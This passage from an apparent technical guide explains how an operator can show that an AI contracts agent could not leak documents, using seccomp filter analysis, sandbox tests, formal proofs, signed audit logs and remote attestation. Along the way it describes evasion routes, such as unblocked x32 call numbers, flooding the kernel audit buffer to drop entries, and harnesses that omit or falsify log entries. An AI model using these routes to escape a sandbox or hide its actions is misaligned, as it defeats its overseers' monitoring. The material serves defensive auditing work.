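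A filter's bytes can change without changing its policy, for example if a new version of the library that builds the filter puts the same comparisons in another order.

### Evaluating every path

The auditor can check whether two filters are equivalent, or whether either one matches the policy, by working out their verdict on every call. This is possible because a filter has no loops, so the number of paths is finite.

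The 16-instruction filter has 12 paths: one for the wrong architecture, one for numbers above the limit, one for each of the nine refused calls and one for everything else. It looks only at the architecture code and the call number. A simulator can run it on all 4,294,967,296 possible call numbers for 64-bit x86 in a few minutes, with this result:

| Verdict | Call numbers |
|---|---|
| Return an error | 9 |
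| Carry out the call | 1,073,741,815 |
| Kill the process | 3,221,225,472 |

Nearly all the permitted numbers are not yet assigned to a system call. A filter built from a forbidden list would therefore permit any new call that a future kernel assigns to one of them. If the filter were built from an allowed list, the middle row would contain only the listed calls.

An auditor cannot run every case for a filter that also tests arguments, because a single argument has 2^64 possible values. The auditor can instead list the conditions on each path that ends in permission and check whether a forbidden call could meet them. For example, one filter tries to block internet sockets by comparing the whole 64-bit argument with 2. A filter can load only 32 bits at a time, so it compares the two halves separately, and one path permits the call whenever the upper half is not zero, which lets 4,294,967,298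 through. Programs called constraint solvers can search for such values automatically. They also help with large filters whose paths split and rejoin many times, since each split can double the number of paths.

### Trying the forbidden actions

The other parts of the sandbox are harder to analyse than the filter without running them. The tester from outside the operations team therefore also runs a program that tries to send data out of the sandbox. The harness should run this program exactly as it runs the model's code, because a sandbox that the tester starts by hand may have different settings.

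A failed attempt is weak evidence on its own that the sandbox blocked the action. An upload, for example, may fail because the remote machine is down or the test program contains a typo. Each test therefore needs a control, which is the same attempt made from outside the sandbox, on the same server and at about the same time. If the control also fails, the test doesn't show whether the sandbox blocks the action.

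The firm's firewall complicates this because it blocks every destination except the model provider, so a control run outside the sandbox would also fail to reach an outside website. The tester can instead set up a receiving program on the server's own network address. An ordinary process can reach that address without passing through the firewall, but a process in the sandbox should not be able to reach it. The tester should send made-up contract text, then check whether it arrived and whether the sending process reported an error.

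| Attempt | Expected result in the sandbox | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Create a socket | "Operation not permitted" | The socket opens |
| Connect to the receiver, with the seccomp filter removed | "Network is unreachable" | The text arrives |
| Connect to the receiver, with the filter and network namespace removed | "Permission denied", from Landlock | The text arrives |
| Set up io_uring | "Operation not permitted" | The kernel creates a queue |
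| Open a file in the harness's folder | "No such file or directory" | The file opens |
| Write to every descriptor above the first three | None is open | Text arrives through a connection left open on purpose |

The second and third rows are included because one safeguard can hide a fault in another. With the full sandbox in place, the seccomp filter refuses to create a socket, so the program never tests the network namespace. If the namespace had a connection to the outside, nobody would notice until the filter failed. The operator relied on the namespace as the second safeguard on 12 January. These two tests need a separate copy of the sandbox with no real contracts in it.

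The tester should also confirm that permitted actions work, because a tool process that crashes as soon as it starts will pass every test above. If the restrictions use a list of allowed system calls, a program that reads the clock may run on the test server and fail on another, because some machines need a system call to read the clock and others don't. The Linux kernel documentation recommends testing with a clock setting that forces the real call.

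### Common faults

Most of the faults below come from the order in which things start, or from a failure that the launcher ignores.

| Fault | How it can arise | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Filter applied after a helper started | The harness keeps a Python process ready to save time, and the launcher adds the filter later | The helper has a Seccomp value of 0 |
| One unfiltered thread | A library starts a thread before the launcher installs the filter | One thread's status file has a Seccomp value of 0, although the main file has 2 |
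| Fallback without a sandbox | A required program or kernel feature is missing, and the launcher continues with a warning | Seccomp and NoNewPrivs are 0, the namespaces are the harness's, and the forbidden actions succeed |
| Inherited connection | The harness fails to close a descriptor | The descriptor list includes a socket, and text written to it arrives |
| Outdated filter | An update reaches some servers but not others | The bytes differ from the approved copy |
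| Suspended filter | An administrator is debugging the process | TracerPid is not 0 |

A helper that started before the control group existed may not be on the group's list. The inspection program should therefore also search for unlisted processes running under the tool process's user account. That account has no other purpose on the server, so any it finds need an explanation.

Linux has an option that applies a new filter to all of a process's threads at once. According to the Linux man-pages, the operation fails if another thread has already added a different filter to itself. The kernel then doesn't attach the new filter and returns that thread's ID, a positive number, whereas most system calls report failure as −1. A launcher that checks only for −1 would mistake the failure for success and run the model's code without the filter.

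The fallback is the most dangerous fault in the table because it removes every restriction at once. Some widely used software falls back by default, as Claude Code does when bubblewrap is missing. The operator can test for this by deleting bubblewrap from a test machine and checking that the launcher refuses to start anything.

### What a run of failed attempts is worth

The formula for days without a leak also covers failed attempts, if each attempt to send a contract succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The largest *p* that is still consistent with *n* failures at the usual 95 per cent level makes the chance of *n* failures equal to 0.05:

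(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 failed attempts, the upper bound is 3/300, or about 1 per cent. The tester would need three million failed attempts to lower it to one in a million.

A bound of 1 per cent is weak protection against anyone who can keep trying. If *p* were 1 per cent, an agent that made 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

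The larger problem is that *p* describes the tester's attempts, and an agent will not choose its attempts in the same way. Suppose the filter lacks the step that blocks the x32 call numbers. The tester runs 300 different Python programs, each of which tries to connect to a different address. All 300 fail because Python's libraries use the ordinary call numbers, which the filter blocks. The formula gives a bound of 1 per cent, which is correct for programs like these because their true rate is zero. But an agent that reads the error message will get a socket the first time it tries the x32 number, and running more of these Python programs would not have revealed this.

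Let *H* be the set of attempts that would get past the restrictions. The tests put an upper limit on the share of the tester's attempts that are in *H*. If an agent is looking for a way out, its chance of choosing an attempt in *H* depends on how well it searches. That chance can be close to 1 even if none of the tester's attempts are in *H*.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A filter returns the same result for the same call, so repeating one test 300 times provides little more evidence than running it once. Repetition is useful for intermittent faults, such as a launcher that sometimes starts a helper too early. If such a fault occurs at random, 3/*n* is a fair estimate.

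Tests are good at finding mistakes in how the operator assembled the sandbox, but they are poor evidence that there is no way around it, because showing that requires an argument that covers all inputs. Enumerating every path through the seccomp filter provides such an argument for the filter. Researchers have used formal proof for the software that runs the filter and for the kernel underneath.

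### A proof about filters

An auditor reads back the program that the launcher supplied, but the kernel runs a converted version of it, often in the processor's own instructions. A mistake in the conversion could let a forbidden call through.

*Jitk*, by Wang, Lazar and colleagues, lists real mistakes of this kind. The Linux translator for x86 processors once counted a 5-byte jump instruction as 6 bytes, so a filter could jump to the wrong place, where an attacker might have put instructions. A change meant to speed up division made 65,536 divided by 65,537 come out as 1 instead of 0. The libraries that help programmers write filters have had translation errors too.

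In 2014, Wang and colleagues built a replacement translator called Jitk and used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify it. Programmers write rules such as "allow this call" in a simple language. The proof then has three parts:

- The filter that Jitk produces gives the same verdicts as the rules.
- Encoding the filter to send it to the kernel, and decoding it there, leaves it unchanged.
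- The processor instructions that Jitk generates give the same verdicts as the filter.

Wang and colleagues proved that if Jitk accepts a policy, the resulting code enforces it for every possible system call. They also proved that the code always finishes and never uses more than a fixed amount of the kernel's stack memory. Jitk's own implementation is about 520 lines long, and its proof about 2,300. Jitk relies on CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, for the last stage of translation.

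The proof assumes that the rest of the Linux kernel works, including the code that gives the filter the correct call number and enforces its decision. It also assumes that Coq, the OCaml compiler, the assembler and about 70 lines of unverified input and output code work correctly. The code compiled by CompCert expected its input on the stack, but Linux passed it in a register, so Wang and colleagues had to write a small wrapper by hand to connect the verified code to the kernel.

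Jitk was a research prototype, and an ordinary Linux kernel comes with its own translator, so the proof is not direct evidence about the contracts server. The proof also doesn't show that the operator chose the right rules. If the operator forgets to block socketpair, Jitk will correctly translate a policy that allows it.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it provides only a few basic services, such as memory, threads, messages between programs and access control. Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code behaves exactly as its specification requires. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, then proved two security properties of the kernel, using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL.

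Sewell and colleagues start from a policy that groups everything on the machine into components and lists what each may do to the others. The first property, integrity, is that a component's calls to the kernel can change only what the policy lets it change. The second, authority confinement, is that those calls never give any component more rights than the policy allows. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether this second property holds for every system. Sewell and colleagues proved it for one kernel, seL4, and a restricted class of policies, in about 10 person-months and 10,500 lines of proof. Two earlier attempts to show that seL4 follows the take-grant model had difficulty because a single seL4 call can do the work of several take-grant steps.

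The policy must not give the component in question complete control over another component. If one component can send rights to another in a message, the policy must treat the two as having complete control over each other. A trusted component may break these conditions, but then the theorem doesn't cover its actions, and somebody has to verify its code separately.

Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must keep the networks apart. The component that passes the traffic is a full copy of Linux, which nobody could verify. The theorem still limits what Linux can do, because Linux has access to only one of the networks. A small trusted component sets up these connections and has access to both networks, so its own code needs a proof.

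The firm could use the same design for the contracts agent. Each tool process would run in a copy of Linux on top of seL4, and that copy would have no right to use the network. Even a program that took complete control of it could not write to the network card. The harness would correspond to the small trusted component, since it has access to both the contracts and the network.

Integrity limits what a component can change, but the firm's customers care about what others can learn. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code also control the flow of information. According to slides by NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where they worked, the proof did not cover timing channels. It also excluded interrupts from devices and required the operator to turn off direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without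 going through the processor. Most network cards and disks use both features. Proofs now exist for other processors too, and the seL4 project recently completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM.

The remaining assumptions are unusually specific. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and the kernel's management of the processor's caches. Devices with direct memory access must be absent or behave properly.

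The record since 2009 suggests that the proofs are worth having. The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time, people found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and in versions the proofs do not cover, such as those for several processor cores or for Intel's virtualisation features. To run Linux on top of seL4 on a typical Intel server, the contracts agent's firm would need those virtualisation features, so it would be relying on an unverified version.

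### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has applied similar methods to software that it now runs commercially. Its servers run many customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor. AWS moved the part that isolates the virtual machines from each other into a small separate program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and the rest of the hypervisor no longer has direct access to customers' data. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. According to *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi), the engine is now part of every virtual machine that uses AWS's Graviton5 processor.

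AWS proved that the verified operations behave as specified, always finish and make no memory errors. It also proved integrity, meaning that operations on one virtual machine do not affect another's private data, and confidentiality. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains confidentiality with two imaginary machines that differ only in a private value. An observer who cannot tell the machines apart before an operation must still be unable to tell them apart afterwards. A program that sets a public value according to the private one fails this test. Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce such a rule. A proof can still establish it, because the proof covers all possible runs.

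The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines but do not yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the proofs are complete for the operations that manage virtual machines and their power, and for some of the code that handles memory faults. The proofs do not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, which include most network cards. They also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, so a customer's expert could check whether the theorems mean what the announcements suggest.

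If the firm moved its contracts server to one of these machines, the proofs would support the claim that another AWS customer could not read the contracts from the server's memory. They would not support the claim about the agent, because the firm's virtual machine is allowed to use its own network connection, and an ordinary Linux kernel inside that machine still enforces the boundary between the tool process and the harness.

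## What a signed audit log can and cannot show

The contracts claim covers the whole of January, but tests and inspections happen only at particular times. For evidence about the time between them, operators usually rely on an audit log, a record of events in the order they happened. Cryptography can make later changes to the log detectable, but it cannot recover a record that was never made.

### Where the entries come from

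The harness usually writes the most readable log, because every prompt, reply and tool call passes through it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common signed format for such logs. However, the harness can record only a tool process's input and output. When the model calls a tool to run ten lines of Python, the harness can record the code and its output, but not which files and sockets the program opened.

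The Linux kernel can record system calls with a component called Linux Audit. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing systems with strict timing requirements, describes how it works. When a program makes a system call, the kernel compares it with rules that an administrator has set. If a rule matches, the kernel creates an entry, puts it in a memory buffer and returns to the program. A separate background process later saves the entries to disk.

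Seccomp can also log a filter's decisions. An administrator chooses which types of decision the kernel may log, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, a plain "allow" cannot be one of them. To log a permitted call, the filter has to return a separate decision that both allows the call and logs it.

The log can also omit refusals. According to the Linux man-pages, when a filter refuses a call by returning an error code, the kernel normally logs the refusal only if the process turned on logging when it installed the filter. The contracts filter refuses calls this way. If the launcher doesn't turn on logging, an agent could try to create a socket a thousand times without adding a seccomp entry to the log.

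### How entries get lost

The kernel's buffer has a fixed size. If programs make system calls faster than the background process can save the entries, the buffer fills up and the kernel discards some entries. A program can cause this on purpose, and it needs no root privileges to do so. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls a program that floods the log a "super producer". In the paper's tests, the widely used logging tool Sysdig lost up to 90 per cent of events during a flood. A hijacked tool process could therefore flood the log by opening the same permitted file over and over, and try to reach the network while entries are being discarded.

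Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured losses under seven heavy workloads, including a simulated mail server and a Linux kernel compilation. Nitro is their own system.

| Logger | Entries lost, lowest to highest workload |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2, which adds cryptographic protection to Linux Audit | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit, which has no such protection | 0% to 4.9% |
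| Nitro, which has it built in | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2 lost at least 90 per cent of entries in six of the seven tests. An ordinary server is much less busy than the servers in these tests, and so is the contracts server, unless somebody deliberately overloads it.

Uploading a contract takes at least four system calls. If each entry had an independent 98 per cent chance of being lost, all four would be missing about 92 per cent of the time. If the chance were 2.2 per cent, this would happen about once in four million uploads. But losses are not independent, because a full buffer drops many entries in a row, and an attacker can choose when to fill it. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that the log would record an attack.

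Jiang and colleagues' system, NoDrop, makes each program save its own log entries. When a program's buffer is full, the program has to empty it before continuing, so a flood of entries mainly slows the program that causes it. The operator of the contracts agent can reduce the problem more simply by logging only what is needed to support the claim, such as the start of each tool process and each refused call. Linux Audit also counts the entries it drops, and the auditor should ask for this count with the log.

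Entries are also vulnerable while they wait in a memory buffer. If a tool process exploits a kernel flaw to gain root privileges, the entries recording the attack's system calls may still be in the buffer, where the attacker can delete them. These are the entries an investigator would most want. Nitro reduces this risk by protecting each entry inside the kernel as soon as it is created, so the attacker has no time to reach it first.

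### Chaining the entries

The protection starts with a hash function, which turns any data into a short digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives it too. In a hash chain, each entry has a link calculated from the entry itself and the link before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the text of entry number *i*, H is the hash function, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. A short run of the contracts agent might produce this log:

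| *i* | Entry | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02, tool process 4127 starts | *h*₁ = H(*h*₀, 1, *m*₁) |
| 2 | 10:14:03, process 4127 opens contract 17 | *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, 2, *m*₂) |
| 3 | 10:14:04, the filter refuses to create a socket for process 4127 | *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, 3, *m*₃) |
| 4 | 10:14:06, process 4127 ends | *h*₄ = H(*h*₃, 4, *m*₄) |

An auditor checks the log by recalculating every link. Suppose an administrator wants to hide the refused attempt and changes entry 3 to "process 4127 opens a library file". The recalculated third link no longer matches *h*₃. The administrator could replace *h*₃ with the new value, but then the recalculated fourth link won't match *h*₄, because the logger calculated *h*₄ from the old *h*₃. If the administrator replaces *h*₄ as well, every link matches again.

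If the administrator deletes entry 3 instead, the numbering jumps from 2 to 4, and the link calculated from *h*₂ doesn't match *h*₄. The administrator can remove both signs of the deletion by renumbering the last entry and recalculating its link.

The administrator can delete entries 3 and 4 from the end of the log even more easily, because the remaining links are already correct. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in *BioFirewall* that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain itself, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs the last link and the number of entries from a source outside the log.

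| Change | Other links left alone | Later links recalculated | Auditor already holds *h*₄ and the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 3 | Link fails | Log verifies | Detected |
| Delete entry 3 | Link fails | Log verifies | Detected |
| Cut off entries 3 and 4 | Log verifies | Nothing to recalculate | Detected |

A hash chain that stays entirely on the operator's server detects accidental changes and clumsy edits, but not a careful rewrite by somebody with full access. Ali and colleagues say this about their own system, which screens genome-editing plans written by AI agents. The same administrator controls the system's log and the program that checks it.

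### Signatures and replaceable keys

The logger can sign the latest link with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact version of the log, but it doesn't prevent that person from signing a different version later. If the key is on the contracts server, the firm or an intruder with root access can rewrite the log and sign it again.

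Changing the key after every entry protects earlier entries from an intruder. The logger starts with a secret key *k*₁, which the auditor also has. It uses *k*₁ to calculate a tag for the first entry, derives the next key as *k*₂ = H(*k*₁), and erases *k*₁. It does the same for each later entry. If an intruder takes over the server after entry 4, only *k*₅ is left. The intruder can forge entry 5 and everything after it, but changing entry 3 would require *k*₃, which nobody can get by running the hash function backwards. The auditor can calculate every key from *k*₁ and check all the tags.

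The cryptographers Bellare and Yee first formally defined this property, now known as forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a method that uses little computation to keep an intruder from reading the entries made before a break-in, or from changing or destroying them undetected.

Tags on individual entries do not reveal whether the end of the log is missing, because an intruder could delete the last entries along with their tags. One solution is to keep a single tag that depends on all the entries so far and overwrite it with each new entry. The intruder cannot recover an earlier value from this tag. But if the logger also saves old tags next to the log, the intruder can delete the recent entries and restore the tag that matched the shorter log. Zhao and colleagues found this weakness in an earlier logger, KennyLoggings,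 and Nitro avoids it by encrypting its saved tags.

Forward integrity assumes that the logger was honest until the break-in. This is reasonable if the danger is a tool process that escapes from its sandbox. It is much less reasonable if the danger is the firm, which could have kept a copy of *k*₁ when it set up the server and used it to rewrite all of January's log entries. A customer who doubts the firm needs evidence that the firm cannot recalculate.

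### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

The simplest outside check on the log is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest link and the number of entries, held by another party. The firm could send one to a customer every hour. If the firm later changes an entry from before a checkpoint, it can no longer produce a log that matches that checkpoint.

To check a hash chain against a checkpoint, however, the customer has to go through all the entries. A log of the contracts agent may contain text from other customers' contracts, so the firm can't simply hand it over. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this with a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of the entries in pairs. For the four entries above, the logger calculates:

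- *a* = H(*m*₁), *b* = H(*m*₂), *c* = H(*m*₃) and *d* = H(*m*₄)
- *e* = H(*a*, *b*) and *f* = H(*c*, *d*)
- the root, H(*e*, *f*)

The firm gives the customer the root as a checkpoint. To prove later that entry 3 is in the log, the firm hands over *m*₃, *d* and *e*. The customer calculates *c* from *m*₃, then *f* from *c* and *d*, then the root from *e* and *f*, and compares the result with the checkpoint. The customer learns nothing readable about the other entries unless it can guess their text and test the guess against a digest. Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed a proof of 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

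The tree can also show that the firm has only added to the log since an earlier checkpoint. When the log had two entries, its root was *e*. A customer who kept *e* needs only *f* to calculate the new root. If the result matches the firm's, the first two entries are unchanged. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) uses proofs like these to catch a publisher who adds an entry to a log and later removes it.

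A dishonest firm could still keep two internally consistent versions of the log and show different versions to different customers. Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to compare the checkpoints they receive, or the logger to publish its checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones. They also point out that a logger can safely tamper with any event or checkpoint it knows nobody will check.

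*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents and publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain. In tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every split of the log into two versions, with no false alarms. Recording added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the checkpoints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Bindschaedler et al. recommend a blockchain mainly for parties who have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance. The firm and its customers could agree on a timestamping service, which would be simpler.

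The firm can rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint without detection until it sends the next one. Suppose that on 12 January the tool processes ran without their filter from 10:10 to 10:50, and the firm sends checkpoints on the hour. Nobody outside the firm holds a digest covering those 40 minutes until 11:00. The operations team therefore has ten minutes to replace the log of that period with one that shows the filter running, and any later check against the 11:00 checkpoint will confirm the false version. More frequent checkpoints would leave less time for rewriting, but they would not help if the logger never recorded the entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

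### Why a verified log may be incomplete

Zhao compares two possible histories with identical records to prove that the audited party's records alone can never support such a claim. The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but does not invent any, and that independent parties accurately record what passes through them.

The harness's log alone cannot establish the claim that the contracts agent sent nothing to anyone but the model provider in January. If the agent also sent one contract to a stranger and the harness left that out of the log, an auditor who has only the log would receive the same file as if the contract had never been sent. Any fixed rule for judging the file must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the contract was sent and "contradicted" would be wrong if it was not, so "undecidable" is the only verdict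 that is never wrong.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this, because the harness applies them only to the entries it writes, so the log verifies in both Januaries. In one case from Zhao's email example, the agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments and passes every check, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The fourth email doesn't show whether the agent broke the policy, because a person might have sent it.

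A log can still be evidence against the party that wrote it. If the harness's own log shows that the agent uploaded a contract, the auditor can treat the claim as contradicted, because in Zhao's model the harness never invents actions. In practice, the auditor should also rule out a faulty entry.

The proof assumes that a forbidden action could happen without changing any record outside the audited party's control. An operator can make that assumption false by adding an independent record, or by making it impossible to act without creating one. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes the second approach. The software writes an entry for each listed kind of action before it lets the action take effect. An outside service receives only digests and signs the start and end of each session with a key the operator never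 holds, so a log with its end cut off would lack the closing signature.

The software covers only the kinds of action on its list. If it records tool calls, the log will have an entry for "run Python" but none for a connection that the Python program opens. The software also runs on the operator's machine, and Keita and Homan acknowledge, in discussing the same system's use for research results, that someone who controls the operating system could defeat such software. It therefore protects well against a hijacked agent, but a customer who distrusts the firm still needs a record from outside the firm.

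### Testing agent logs against an outside ledger

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested how well people and models can check the logs that real harnesses write. The study first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that the framework itself wrote and could add to but not change, and the other thirteen kept neither kind of record. A language model made these judgments and had to cite the relevant lines of code. A second model from another company also found no independently checkable record in any of the 16.

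In one experiment, researchers added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as the theory predicts, because the harness calculated the chain over the false entries.

Omissions also happened without any interference. The widely used harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If a reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it, prompts the model for a single call, and leaves both messages out of the saved log. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. If a contracts agent used this harness, a rejected reply might contain the agent's only attempt to upload a contract, and the log would look normal without it.

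Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered copies with the originals. Two of the three models that read them flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies. The third flagged 85 per cent, but also 42 per cent of the originals. A human panel flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals. The same models could usually work out from the log what had gone wrong in the software the agent was fixing, so a log may be useful for finding a bug but unreliable as evidence.

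The solution that worked was a ledger outside the harness. A separate program between the harness and the model copied every message into the ledger, which also recorded each process that started and each file that changed. Dai and colleagues then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Anything that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and anything that appeared only in the log had been invented or changed.

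The most demanding test ran three of the harnesses with a model from a new vendor, after all the comparison rules had been fixed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 untouched logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of those logs, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped replies from them.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions chosen in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs. Most of the untouched logs it flagged contained a final tool output that the harness had never sent back to the model. After Dai and colleagues extended their list of exceptions, only one false alarm remained. The result with the new vendor's model is stronger evidence because they couldn't adjust the rules to fit the logs.

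They also tried to defeat the ledger. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model or the log received it. The copied messages contained the same false result, but the ledger's process records included the failed test's exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. The comparison caught the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. In another experiment, a model with access to the comparison rules got 35 fabricated claims past the comparison by repeating genuine sentences from the log. A one-line fix stopped this in the next round.

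The tests covered five harnesses and tasks lasting at most seven minutes, and in most tests a script made the alterations. A determined operator would have more time and more options. The experiments also rely on the operator, who runs the ledger, being honest. Dai and colleagues reduced this dependence by getting the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the runs with the new vendor's model. Every copy matched the ledger exactly.

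### A second writer for the contracts agent

A second writer is a party that keeps its own record of the same events and is not controlled by the agent or its harness. The contracts server has several candidates, which differ in whom they are independent of.

| Writer | What it records | Who could alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, with entries copied to another machine | Process starts, chosen system calls and refusals | Anyone with root access, before the copy leaves | Calls outside the rules, and dropped entries |
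| Firewall | Connections that leave the server | The network team | The content of encrypted traffic, and transfers within the server |
| Model provider | Prompts and replies | The provider | Anything that did not go to the model |

The kernel's record is independent of the harness, so it is good evidence if the worry is a faulty harness. But the operations team has root access, so the record is weak evidence if the worry is the firm itself. A separate team keeps the firewall's record, but the firm employs that team too. Only the provider is outside the firm, and its copies cover a single route.

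The firewall's log is a strong second record for the first route on the worksheet, because every connection to another machine has to pass through the firewall. If the log is complete and contains only connections to the provider, no tool process sent a contract directly to anyone else. The log cannot support the other part of the claim, that no tool process passed data to another program on the server, so the auditor needs the kernel's record for that part.

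The records are useful only if somebody compares them. The auditor could match each model call in the harness's log with the provider's copy, and each connection in the firewall's log with a period when the harness was making model calls. An unmatched item in either direction needs an explanation. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, which also keeps contract text out of another log.

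### From "did not" to "could not"

If a signed audit log for January is complete and contains no forbidden transfers, it supports the claim that the agent made none that month. It doesn't show that the agent couldn't have made one, because even a complete record of actions doesn't show which other actions were possible.

One reliable log entry is enough to refute the inability claim if it records either a successful connection from a tool process to an outside machine or a tool process starting with no restrictions.

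Refused attempts are more helpful to the operator. Entry 3 in the example shows that the filter was working for process 4127 at 10:14:04 and that it stopped a real program rather than a tester's. The entry doesn't show whether the filter was working for process 4128, which the launcher started separately. It also doesn't show that the model was trying to leak a contract, since harmless programs can trigger refusals too.

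A log that shows no refused attempts for a month is hard to interpret. Perhaps no program tried to create a socket, or the launcher did not turn on logging for refusals, or the filter was missing and the calls succeeded. The operator can rule out some of these by having the harness run a small test program every hour that tries to create a socket. Each test should add a refusal to the log. If a refusal is missing, something is wrong with the filter, the logging or the test, and the operator knows which hour to investigate.

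To support the claim that an agent could not perform an action, the log has to include the restrictions as well as the actions. If the inspection program logs what it finds in each tool process, along with a digest of the filter's instructions, the log shows what each process was able to do when it started. The auditor can then combine this entry with the analysis of the filter's paths. Later checks of the descriptors also need to be logged.

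This record must also be complete, but completeness is easier to check for processes than for everything a process might do. Suppose that on one day the harness's log lists 212 tool processes, the kernel recorded 212 starts, and the inspection program wrote 205 entries. Seven processes ran without a recorded inspection. They may all have had the full set of restrictions and sent nothing, but nobody can confirm that from these entries. Unless another record shows what restrictions those seven processes had, the worksheet's decision rule makes the claim undecidable for the month.

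## Proving the restrictions to someone who does not control the machine

Most of the evidence for the contracts claim comes from a server where the firm has root access. The firm could show a customer the source code of a secure launcher and run a different one. The inspection program's log would not reveal this if the firm had replaced the inspection program too. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, and the customer can check the signature.

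Remote attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two common TEEs for servers, this area is a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so even an administrator of the host should be unable to read it. To use attestation, the firm would move the harness, the launcher and the tool processes into such a virtual machine.

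### How remote attestation works

For the contracts agent, the procedure would have five steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the first software it loads, and each piece of software then does the same for the next piece before running it. These digests, called measurements, go into protected registers.
2. The customer picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the firm.
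3. Software inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the hardware and asks for a quote, which is a signed copy of the measurements and the nonce.
4. The hardware signs the quote with a private key that the firm cannot read.
5. The customer checks the quote.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists what the customer has to check. A chain of certificates must link the signature to the processor's manufacturer. The measurements must match the values the customer expects, and the nonce must be the one the customer has just sent.

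One register can hold many measurements because software can add to it but cannot overwrite it. To add component number *i*, the hardware replaces the old value *r*ᵢ₋₁ with

*r*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ₋₁, H(*component i*)).

This works like the hash chain in an audit log, except that nobody can recalculate the register from an earlier point without restarting the virtual machine. If the firm loads a modified launcher, the register ends up with a different value, which the launcher cannot change back. Intel TDX has one register for the software present at launch and several run-time registers for what loads later. *Proving Attributes about Confidential Compute Services with Validation and Endorsement Services*, by Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara, includes a diagram of a typical arrangement, in which the launch register covers the firmware and separate run-time registers cover the operating system and the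 service that runs on it.

The nonce prevents the firm from reusing an old quote. Without it, the firm could save a quote from 11 January, when the server was running the right software, and show it to a customer who asks on the 12th. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* calls this a replay attack.

The firm could also pass the nonce to another, properly configured machine and return that machine's quote. To prevent this, the software inside the virtual machine creates a key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the quote's custom data field. The customer then uses that key to encrypt everything it sends, so only the software that the quote describes can read it.

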